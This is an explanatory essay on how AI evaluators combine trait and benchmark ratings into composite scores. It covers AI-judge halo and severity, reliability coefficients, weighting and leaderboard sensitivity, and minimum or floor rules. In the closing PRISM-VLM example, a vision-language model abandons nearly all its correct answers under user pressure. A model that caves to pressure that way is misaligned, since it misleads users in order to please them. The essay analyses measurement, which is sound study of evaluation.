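In *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, Fried and Nesse (2015) wrote that scores that count symptoms are valid if depression is a single condition and all the symptoms are equally good signs of its severity, but they doubted both assumptions. In a related study, described in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, they found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 patients diagnosed with depression. The most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of patients.

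The count depends on how finely one divides the symptoms. With nine symptoms marked present or absent, only 227 combinations satisfy the diagnostic rule, so a count of 1,030 requires a finer division. How often each profile occurs also matters. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) examined these frequencies in large sets of patient records in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*. According to the National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, they found 222 combinations in the depression data, but the ten most common covered 55.4% of the people with the disorder. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* reports a similar pattern, with eight of 167 profiles covering 55.6% of cases. The most common profile in that study, at 25.2%, was having all nine symptoms.

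These later results weaken the claim that nearly every patient is different. They still don't justify relying on the total, because close to half of the patients in both studies fell outside the common profiles. A common profile also isn't evidence of a single condition. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* tested the nine standard symptoms and found that they don't form one dimension, even though a widely used reliability coefficient for them was about 0.7, a value many researchers accept.

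An evaluator of AI models could run the same count. They could take all the models with a composite near 7, for example, and count how many have roughly equal ratings and how many have one very low rating offset by two high ones. The total describes these models fairly if nearly all of them are like Model B, but if many are like Model A, it leaves out what a user most needs to know.

### The halo effect

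When ratings of different traits correlate, the traits may have a common cause, but the correlation can also come from the rater. In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences every specific rating, so a teacher impressed by an essay also marks its grammar too generously.

A halo effect can make unrelated traits look like a single factor. Suppose honesty and refusal are unrelated across models, but an AI judge rates models with a polished style higher on both. If the effect of style varies as much across models as each trait does, the two ratings will correlate at 0.5. A one-factor model would fit these ratings well, but the factor would measure polish.

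The best recent evidence on halo in AI judges comes from school essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested twelve AI judges from four providers on 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays. He fixed his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The judges rated the Portuguese essays on five competencies from the rubric of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored each essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English part. Such a complete design is practically impossible with human raters, and it makes an essay's quality easier to separate from a judge's habits.

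A raw correlation between scores on two competencies is poor evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model with terms for the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency, then examined the residuals, the parts of the scores those terms didn't explain. If a judge's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together from essay to essay, something other than those three terms is affecting them. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 among the judges.

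The planned comparison with people was inconclusive. Trained human raters' residual halo was near zero on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, and they rated different traits from those in the Portuguese exam. Sunkavalli then added an unplanned check in which the AI judges rated the same traits of the same English essays as the humans.

| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
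|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, with good reason. He commissioned the check after he knew the first result, and the human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when he fitted them in one model with the AI judges. A measure that depends this much on the analysis can't settle a close comparison. Even a firm result would show only that AI judges are no worse than people, whose ratings have shown halo effects for as long as psychologists have studied them.

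He also tested a remedy with more immediate use. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This result is relevant to tools like Petri, whose judge rates all the dimensions after reading a transcript once. Separate calls for all 38 dimensions would be expensive at full scale, raising the number of judgements per model in Petri 2.0 from 1,086 to 41,268. But an evaluator could try them on a sample of transcripts and see how far the correlations between traits drop.

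### Severe and lenient judges

The same audit found much larger differences in severity, or how harshly a judge marks overall. On the Portuguese exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219. On the English essays, the AI judges' average marks differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters' differed by about 1%. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, so a developer who picks a judge by its correlation with human scores won't notice how harsh it is.

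Judges' severity distorts a comparison when it varies within that comparison. If one judge rates honesty and another rates refusal, a difference in severity between them shifts every model's total alike but changes which trait looks weak. If the judge changes between two model releases, the models can appear to have changed. Sunkavalli compared successive versions of judges and found that all five version changes shifted severity. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, lowered the average mark by 133 points on the same essays.

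Sunkavalli's remedy is to have the old and new judges score the same small set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, and the smallest shift needed about 100. Having both judges score a set of old transcripts could also detect shifts in trait ratings, although results from essays may not carry over to judgements of deception or flattery.

### Reliability coefficients

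Evaluators often support a score with a reliability coefficient, which is meant to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences and not measurement error. The most popular kind, which includes Cronbach's alpha, uses the correlations between the items that make up the total. With *K* standardised items and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between them, it is

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

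The formula for alpha doesn't account for why the items correlate. Three unrelated traits whose ratings all correlate at 0.5 because of a halo effect would have an alpha of 0.75, which many researchers would consider respectable. A respectable alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. The six ability tests in McNeish and Wolf's example had an alpha of 0.72, though they clearly measured two abilities.

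Zhu (2026) demonstrated a further problem in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer either contained or did not, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its responses were usable. KR-20, the version of the coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts.

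A perfect judge would therefore have looked no more reliable than one that was wrong on 4.72% of the claims. The average correlation between checklist items was only 0.098, and for ten such items the formula gives a coefficient of 0.52, whoever marks them. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate constant and varied how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they differed widely. Zhu points out that the near-perfect match on the real data was partly luck, because the judge's errors tended to occur together, which pushed the coefficient back up.

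With only one judge and one set of instructions, there is no variation between judges to analyse, so the judge's errors cannot be separated from the other differences. Evaluators can address this by varying the judge or its instructions, or by checking a sample against known answers. Zhu's comparison with the known answers was far more informative than the coefficient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a developer can see that it is too lenient.

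Repeating a judgement is no substitute for checking it against known answers. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two calls were enough to get closely consistent scores from most AI judges, but on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's scores were further from the human marks than the two human raters' marks were from each other. Checking is harder still for traits such as honesty, because evaluators seldom have known answers unless they write the transcripts themselves.

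### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a reflective measure because it treats a model's results on every benchmark as effects of one underlying capability. The slope that Epoch AI estimates for each benchmark corresponds to the loading.

Benchmarks contribute unequally to such an estimate. A small difference in capability changes the expected score about five times as much near 50% as it does near 95%, where the index's S-shaped curve is almost flat.

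In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with the leader. The scale gives GPT-5 a score of 150, 24 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Under the scale's equation, on a benchmark where GPT-5 gets 50%, Claude Fable 5.2 should get about 87% if the benchmark's slope is as gentle as WeirdML's, and over 99% if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's.

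The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a pattern that also produced the strong single factor in the Harbor-Index study. But a strong factor describes how models differ, and it need not correspond to one mechanism inside them. Developers with more computing power and better data tend to improve mathematics, coding and science at the same time, which would make the results correlate even if the skills had nothing else in common. Redundant benchmarks can also give whatever they share extra weight in the index.

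A capability factor is even weaker evidence about character traits, which describe what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The skill a model needs to give an honest account of a difficult subject can also help it flatter a user convincingly. Character might have one general factor or several, and some traits might get worse as capability rises. We can't infer any of this from the fit of the Epoch index, which contains no character ratings.

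Evaluators looking for such a factor would need trait ratings for many models, with each trait judged separately to limit halo effects. Anthropic's first Petri run covered 14 models, which is too few. With 14 models, two unrelated traits will show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. With 36 dimensions, there are 630 pairs of traits to compare.

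## Stated weights and actual influence

In the running example, an evaluator who cares most about honesty might weight honesty at 0.5, resistance to flattery at 0.3 and refusal of harmful requests at 0.2. Model A then comes first with 7.8, ahead of C with 7.3 and B with 7.0. An evaluator who cares most about refusals might use 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, which puts C first with 7.6 and A last with 6.0. B scores 7.0 under any weights that add up to 1, and it comes first with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which give C 6.9 and A 6.6.

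Weights can therefore decide a ranking, but in a weighted sum they don't measure how important each dimension is to the result. People tend to read them as if they did, and the error is sometimes large.

### What a weight fixes

*Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, explains that the weights in a weighted sum set the rate at which one dimension trades against another. With weights of 0.5 for honesty and 0.2 for refusal, a model that loses one point of honesty needs 2.5 more points of refusal to keep its score. Whether it can gain those points depends on how much models differ on refusal. If they all score between 8.5 and 9.5, no model can make up 2.5 points, and refusal will hardly affect the ranking unless its weight is very large.

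The actual influence of a dimension is easy to calculate. Take the composite *Y*, the sum of each rating $x_i$ times its weight $w_i$, and look at its variance across models, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The share that dimension *i* accounts for is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i\,\text{Cov}(x_i, Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the ratings on that dimension rise and fall with the composite. The shares always add up to 100%.

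Suppose a composite has two uncorrelated dimensions, each with a weight of one half, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Each dimension contributes its squared weight times its variance to the composite's variance, which is ¼ × 4 = 1 for the first and ¼ × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the second, or 94% and 6% of the total. The first dimension has four times the standard deviation of the second but sixteen times the influence, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the two dimensions equal influence.

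Something similar happens in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent runs a simulated online clothes shop. Its composite score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (the share of the shop's working periods that the agent attended). All seven models in the main test got full marks for continuity. In composite scores calculated from the models' published averages, business results account for 87% of the variance, reliability for 13% and continuity for none.

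That isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that walks away from the shop should lose points, and the weight on continuity would start to matter as soon as one did. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored only 0.52 for continuity before they trained it on similar tasks. A dimension's influence depends on the group of models being scored, so a builder can't determine it from the formula in advance.

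### Six published indexes

When dimensions correlate, variance shares can be negative or exceed 100%, which makes them hard to interpret as portions of a whole. With equal weights, the shares in the running example are 0% for honesty, −300% for resistance to flattery and 400% for refusal. The arithmetic is correct. The ratings differ by up to six points, but their large contributions nearly cancel, so the composites differ by only a third of a point.

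For this reason Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, prefer the correlation ratio, a measure that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The ratio is calculated by grouping the systems by their rating on dimension *i*, averaging the composite within each group, and dividing the variance of those averages by the composite's total variance. It equals the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that dimension were held fixed. It runs from 0 to 1, and if the composite rises in a straight line with the dimension, it equals their squared correlation. The ratios of correlated dimensions can add up to more than 1, because fixing one dimension partly fixes the others.

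The researchers estimated the ratios for six well-known indexes of universities and countries. The table picks two components of each.

| Index | Components compared | Stated weights | Correlation ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, 2008 | Recruiters' opinions; staff-student ratio | 10%; 20% | 0.54; 0.21 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Alumni with major prizes; staff with major prizes | 10%; 20% | 0.65; 0.72 |
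| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment; life expectancy | 11%; 33% | 0.81; 0.80 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy; income | 33%; 33% | 0.84; 0.90 |
| Index of African Governance | Human development; rule of law | 20%; 20% | 0.50; 0.76 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world; sustainable use of resources | 29%; 29% | 0.06; 0.64 |

Only in the 2010 Human Development Index was the components' influence close to their stated weights. In the Times ranking, recruiters' opinions had half the weight of the staff-student ratio but more than twice the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but the same influence. That index's four indicators correlated so strongly that each put the countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call its weights "little more than cosmetic". In the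 Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components correlated negatively, so one with a weight of 29% had almost no influence.

Choosing better weights may not fix this. The researchers took the five indexes that use a weighted sum and calculated which weights would give each component its announced importance. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a university or country would lose points for doing better on something the index is meant to reward. Their advice to designers includes publishing each component's actual influence and not adding up components that are strongly negatively correlated.

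The correlation ratio doesn't show the direction of a trait's influence. In the running example, resistance to flattery correlates at −0.87 with the equal-weight composite, so models that flatter more tend to score higher overall. Squaring the correlation gives 0.75, which makes the trait seem to count toward the composite as intended. Anyone who uses the ratio on trait scores should also check the sign of the correlation.

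### Equal weights and double counting

Equal weights still require a decision about what to weight equally, though designers often choose them because they seem to avoid a decision. In the running example, the standard deviations are 1 for honesty, 2 for resistance to flattery and about 3 for refusal, so equal weights on the raw ratings give refusal the most influence. The evaluator could instead apply equal weights to standardised ratings, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first. This is equivalent to weighting the raw ratings 55% for honesty, 27% for resistance to flattery and 18% for refusal, and it moves A ahead of C.

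Neither raw nor standardised scores are right in general. Standardising stops a dimension from dominating merely because its ratings vary more, but it also magnifies differences that may not matter. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests, those two percentage points will count as much as the whole range of honesty scores. An evaluator who believes that a point means the same on every dimension has a reason not to standardise.

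With equal weights, a trait's influence also depends on how many dimensions the evaluator divides it into. Suppose the evaluator splits resistance to flattery into two dimensions, perhaps one for praising users and one for going along with their delusions, and each model gets the same rating on both. Resistance to flattery now counts for half the composite, and the equal-weight averages become 7.5 for A, 7.0 for B and 6.75 for C. C drops from first to last, though no model's behaviour has changed.

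Overlap between components has the same effect even when nobody splits one on purpose. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration, all standardised. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with research, the variance shares are 23% for research and 39% for each of the others. The correlation ratios are further apart, at 0.23 for research and 0.66 for each of the others. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times as much influence on the score as research.

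AI leaderboards can have a similar problem. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Scores on two of the benchmarks, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so whatever they share counted twice. By their measure of redundancy, the six scores were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A composite of Petri's default dimensions would have the same problem, because Petri's catch-all rating for "concerning" behaviour draws on the narrower ratings.

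Overlap can be useful because two noisy ratings of one trait are more reliable together than one alone, which is why examiners ask several questions about the same subject. The sensible remedy for double counting is to average the overlapping ratings first and then weight the average as one dimension.

### When weights hardly matter

Psychologists have known for decades that builders of composite scores often don't need to agonise over weights. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that any two reasonable sets of positive weights produce almost the same composite when there are many positively correlated dimensions.

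The mathematics is short. Suppose there are *k* standardised dimensions and every pair correlates at *r*. If two evaluators use weights *w* and *v*, each adding up to 1, the covariance of their composites is

$$(1-r)\sum_i w_i v_i + r$$

Only the first term depends on the weights, and the second term increasingly dominates as *r* rises. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two composites gives their correlation. The table shows this calculation for three dimensions.

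| Correlation between dimensions | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 against equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 against 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The third column compares the two evaluators from the start of this section. If honesty, resistance to flattery and refusal all correlated with one another at 0.5 across models, the evaluators' scores would correlate at 0.93 despite their opposite priorities.

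Adding dimensions also makes differently weighted composites agree more closely, as long as the correlations between dimensions are positive. Suppose one evaluator doubles the weight of half the dimensions and another doubles the weight of the other half. If the dimensions correlate at 0.3 with each other, the two composites correlate at 0.89 with two dimensions and at 0.98 with thirty. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the composites correlate at 0.80 however many dimensions there are.

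Wilks compared composites with each other. Others studied how well a composite predicts an outcome, such as a student's later grades. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace the best-fitting ones "with almost no loss in accuracy". Suppose the best weights for three standardised dimensions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a composite using them correlates at 0.60 with the outcome. Equal weights would give 0.56 if the dimensions were uncorrelated, and 0.59 if they correlated at 0.5. Wainer also showed that equal weights are more robust than fitted ones, which change with every sample.

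In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights were not optimally fitted but, for example, chosen by intuition or all set equal. He argued that even these formulas predict well, and better than unaided experts.

These results hold only under certain conditions, two of which matter a good deal for AI traits. One is that every dimension must point the right way, which for prediction means that a higher rating goes with a better outcome. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) provide a test in *ABAQUS*, which scores 8,168 human languages on how well language technology covers them, using six dimensions: text collections, AI models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel translations. They compared how well a sum with weights fitted to the task and an equal-weight sum predict the performance of AI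 systems in each language.

For reading comprehension, the fitted composite correlated with performance at 0.65 and the equal-weight sum at only 0.29. Grammars and dictionaries were associated with slightly worse performance on this task, so giving them positive weight weakened the equal-weight sum. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, all six dimensions correlated positively with performance, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones (0.23 against 0.20). All six correlations were also positive for translation and sentence retrieval, but there the fitted weights did better, by 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. Equal weights are therefore a good default once someone has checked that each dimension correlates positively with performance.

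The other condition concerns the correlations between the dimensions themselves. They average about −0.4 in the running example, where the table's top row is the relevant one. Sha and Zhao prove a limit for two standardised dimensions that correlate at ρ. For any positive weights, the composite's correlation with at least one of them can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Refusal and resistance to flattery correlate at −0.98 in the running example, so the limit for them is about 0.1. Any composite of the two would be nearly uncorrelated with at least one of them, or negatively correlated with it.

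The sign of a correlation can also depend on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlated at about 0.5, presumably because larger models do better at both. Among 188 better-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64. Weights that hardly matter across a whole leaderboard may therefore still matter for the dozen models that a customer would consider.

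Trait composites also usually lack the outcome that Wainer's and Dawes's results depend on. Nobody has a later "true alignment" grade against which to measure the loss from equal weights. Without such an outcome, the weights reflect what the evaluator values, and a small change in the ranking can't count as a small loss of accuracy.

### The leader and the rest of the ranking

Findings from AI leaderboards appear to conflict because the studies examined different parts of the ranking. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and recorded which model ranked first under each set. The top model differed from the equal-weight leader in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models ranked first at least once.

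The 38% figure comes from drawing evenly among all possible combinations of weights, including some that nobody would defend, and it depends on how widely the weights vary. The leader changed in 19% of draws when the weights stayed closer to equal, in 12% when they stayed closer still, and in 63% when the draws favoured lopsided weights. In the running example, drawing evenly gives C the lead in 49% of cases, A in 47% and B in 4%, so the example's leader is less secure than the leaderboard's.

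All fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlated positively across the full leaderboard. Weights are supposed to make little difference in that situation, and that may well be true for the ranking as a whole. But with thousands of models, the scores at the top are close together, and a change too small to affect the overall correlation can still reorder the top models. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking agreed closely with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.946, where 1 means the same order), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. That model had placed only 441st on mathematics, so although it was a good compromise under equal weights, it was a poor choice for mathematical work.

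Raghuvanshi and colleagues report the opposite result for their simulated shop. They compared their own weights with a version that favours reliability and one that uses only business results. The top four models and the last-placed model kept their ranks under all three weightings, and only two models in the middle swapped places.

Trying three sets of weights is a thin test of whether the ranking depends on them, but the component scores provide stronger evidence. The top four models are in the same order on business and on reliability, the other three score below them on both, and all seven tie on continuity, so no positive weights can change the top four places. The last model is worst on both business and reliability, so its place is fixed too. Checking for this kind of dominance takes a minute and shows which places hold under every positive weighting.

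The claim that people outscore every model depends on the weights, although the ranking of the best models doesn't. Human experts ran the shop with the same tools and averaged 0.708, just ahead of the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 0.700. They were better on reliability (0.944 against 0.852) and slightly worse on business (0.599 against 0.614). The sensitivity test left the experts out, but had it included them, the business-only version would have put DeepSeek first. With continuity kept at 10%, DeepSeek takes the lead when reliability's weight drops from 20% to about 13%.

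Other choices can matter more than weights. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four models took part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, and the composite combined completion, accuracy and resemblance to human behaviour. The models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that ignored completion and accuracy. But many sessions ended too early to measure the behaviour properly. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions they could measure, Qwen3-VL rose from last place to third and its score from 26.4 to 48.3. Sha and Zhao similarly conclude that their ranking depends more on the choice of benchmarks than on the weights.

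The language index shows a third pattern, in which agreement is excellent overall and poor in one region. Massoud and Ahmadi changed each of their six weights at random by up to 50%, a thousand times. Among the 4,559 languages with any resources at all, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.989 on average. Equal weights, a bigger change, gave 0.959. Within bands of the score, the picture was different:

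| Original score | Languages | Rank correlation, random changes | Rank correlation, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 10 | 2,403 | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| 10 to 20 | 518 | 0.866 | 0.220 |
| 20 to 50 | 1,444 | 0.972 | 0.931 |
| 50 to 100 | 194 | 0.992 | 0.950 |

Among languages scoring between 10 and 20, equal weights destroyed most of the original order. This is probably because the band mixes languages that have only grammars and dictionaries, which can score at most 16.7 under the original weights, with languages that have little documentation but some digital resources. Equal weights raise the contribution of grammars and dictionaries from a sixth of the total to a third, which moves the first group above the second. The overall correlation hides this because it mostly reflects the large differences between languages with every resource and languages with almost none.

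A correlation close to 1 between two full rankings is therefore weak reassurance when a decision depends on a narrow band of the ranking. It is more useful to know how far a weight can move before the decision changes. In the running example, C leads under equal weights. If the evaluator lowers refusal's weight from 33% and divides the freed weight between the other two dimensions, A ties with C when refusal reaches 29%. Such a small change is a reason not to read much into C's first place.

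### A revised capability index

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its capability index with version 5. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. (Developers of open-weights models let anyone download the trained parameters, which are also called weights but are unrelated to the weights in a score.) Claude Opus 5.5 now led with 58. The best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though its developer had announced but not yet released its parameters.

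The revision added two tests, upgraded three, removed three and kept four, and it changed the weights at the same time. The announcement doesn't list the weights of version 4.3, so it isn't enough to divide the nine extra points exactly. The published results allow a good estimate of where the new gap comes from, assuming that the index adds up the percentages without rescaling them first.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
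|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 points |
| HLE-Diamond (upgraded) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (upgraded) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests make up half the index but account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The other five tests contribute about one point between them. Kimi scored higher than any other model on one of those five, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

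To keep the gap at 3 points on the new set of tests, the firm would have had to cut the four tests' combined weight from half the index to about a tenth. The new, harder tests therefore explain most of the widening, and any plausible weights would have left a much larger gap than before. But the effects of the tests and the weights can't be fully separated, because a test adds to the gap in proportion to its weight. If the firm had given the four tests 5% each and spread the rest over the other five, the gap would have been about 6 points.

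The upgrade to CritPt, a test of research-level physics, shows how a test's influence on a composite score can grow without any change in its weight. The new version starts from 70 questions and leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi differ by 16 percentage points. If both models could also solve the 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set would differ by only 9 points. Removing questions that every model gets right widens the spread of scores, which increases the test's share of the composite's variance.

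First place is more sensitive to the weights than the gap to Kimi is. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one point overall. Claude was 4 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and 4 behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving about 12 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase Claude's lead but would change its gap to Kimi by less than a point.

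Artificial Analysis describes the result as open-weights models falling "further behind in v5", which is accurate as long as readers notice the words "in v5". The nine points of added distance in October came from the firm's switch to harder tests, which may well measure the gap more accurately than the old ones did. On the same day, the firm launched a separate Progress Index, which uses one continuous scale to track capability over time.

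## Whether strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another

In the running example, Models A and B tie on the equal-weight composite because A's two 9s make up for its 3 on refusing harmful requests. A model with two 10s and a 1 for refusal, the lowest possible rating, would also average 7. Changing the weights only changes how many points on other traits make up for one lost point on refusal, and under any given weights that number stays the same however low the refusal score falls.

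Adding up an index's dimensions lets a gain in one offset a loss in another at a constant rate. Munda and Nardo (2005) point out in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that in a sustainability index built this way, enough economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

Munda and Nardo conclude that designers who want weights to express importance need a different kind of rule, such as one that compares systems in pairs and adds up the weights of the dimensions on which each one wins. But like a win rate, such a rule ignores how far a model falls short on a trait. In the running example, A beats both B and C on two of the three dimensions, so it comes first and stays there until refusal has more than half of the total weight. An evaluator worried about dangerous weaknesses needs a rule that penalises low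 ratings.

### Means, minimums, floors and priorities

Several of these rules belong to one family, the power means. For *n* ratings and a chosen exponent *p*, the power mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean of a set of ratings is their arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, when *p* = 1. As *p* approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratings. When *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the number of ratings divided by the sum of their reciprocals. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest rating.

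| Rule | A (9, 9, 3) | B (7, 7, 7) | C (8, 5, 9) | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.33 | C |
| Geometric mean | 6.24 | 7.00 | 7.11 | C |
| Harmonic mean | 5.40 | 7.00 | 6.88 | B |
| Minimum | 3 | 7 | 5 | B |

B scores 7 under every rule because its ratings are all equal. The more uneven a model's ratings are, the more its score drops as *p* falls. B overtakes C when *p* reaches about −0.5.

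Under all of these rules except the arithmetic mean, the gain in one trait needed to offset a loss in another depends on the model's current ratings. For Model A, offsetting a small drop in refusal takes an equal gain in honesty under the arithmetic mean, a gain three times as large under the geometric mean and nine times as large under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no increase in honesty raises A's score.

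A floor is the lowest acceptable rating on a single dimension. With a floor of 5 on refusal, the evaluator rejects A and compares B and C by their averages. With a floor of 6 on every dimension, only B passes. *AgentAudit* uses a softer version of a floor, capping an agent's total at 30 if the agent does badly on security.

Under strict priority, the evaluator ranks models on the most important trait and looks at the next one only to break ties. If refusal comes first, the order is C, B, A, and if honesty comes first, it is A, C, B. Ratings averaged over hundreds of conversations almost never tie exactly, so the lower-priority traits would almost never count, and even a lead of a hundredth of a point on the top trait would decide the ranking.

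The stricter rules also need ratings to be comparable in ways a sum doesn't require. Suppose the judge who rates honesty becomes three points harsher toward every model. Every model's average falls by one point, so the ranking by average stays the same. But if each model is scored by its lowest rating, the scores become 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and C replaces B in first place although the models haven't changed.

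Doubling every score on one dimension can change a ranking based on sums, but not one based on geometric means. Unlike a sum, however, the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. If the evaluator decided that a 3 was as bad as behaviour could get and subtracted 3 from every rating, A would score 0, C 3.9 and B 4, so B would overtake C. In Stevens's terms, the geometric mean requires a ratio scale, and few trait rubrics come close to one.

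### The case against compensation in safety

The argument for a stricter rule in safety has three premises:

1. Some failures cause harm that good conduct elsewhere can't repair.
2. People who want a model to misbehave look for its weakest point, so its average conduct does not describe what they will get.
3. Readers take a high safety score to mean that a model has no serious weakness.

If all three hold, a high rating on one trait shouldn't make up for a low one on another.

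The premise that a harm is irreparable is easiest to accept when a model helps with a biological weapon, because no number of honest answers would undo that harm. The premise is much less convincing for flattery. One flattering reply usually does little damage, and a user might reasonably accept a few in return for more accurate answers.

The point about adversaries applies mostly to misuse. Someone who wants harmful help can rephrase a request until the model complies, or try another model. Hardly anyone attacks a model to make it flatter other people, although users who want praise may well switch to a model that gives it.

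People read a safety score as a guarantee in some settings but not others. A company deciding whether to release a model probably reads it that way, but a person picking a writing assistant may only want the best one overall.

The argument therefore supports setting minimum scores on dimensions where failures are irreversible and people deliberately look for them, but not using the lowest score across all dimensions as the composite.

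The minimum has serious drawbacks too. It discards most of the information, since a model with ratings of 7, 10 and 10 ties with one that has three 7s. Measurement error also tends to lower it. Suppose a model's true score is 7 on every dimension, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of three ratings will average about 6.2, and the lowest of 38, the number of dimensions in Petri, will average about 4.9.

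The noisiest dimension tends to decide the outcome. If rating errors have a standard deviation of two points on one dimension and half a point on the others, a model that deserves a 7 will score below 6 about 31% of the time on the noisy dimension and about 2% of the time on each of the others. Floors have this problem too, so an evaluator who sets one should first check that the rating is reliable.

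In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) scored 42 small vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on seven measures and combined the results with a harmonic mean. One measure, which they call sycophancy resistance, is the share of correct answers that a model keeps through three rounds of pressure from a user. Gemma-3-4B kept only 1.1% of its correct answers. Its composite was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary average of its seven scores would have been 0.38.

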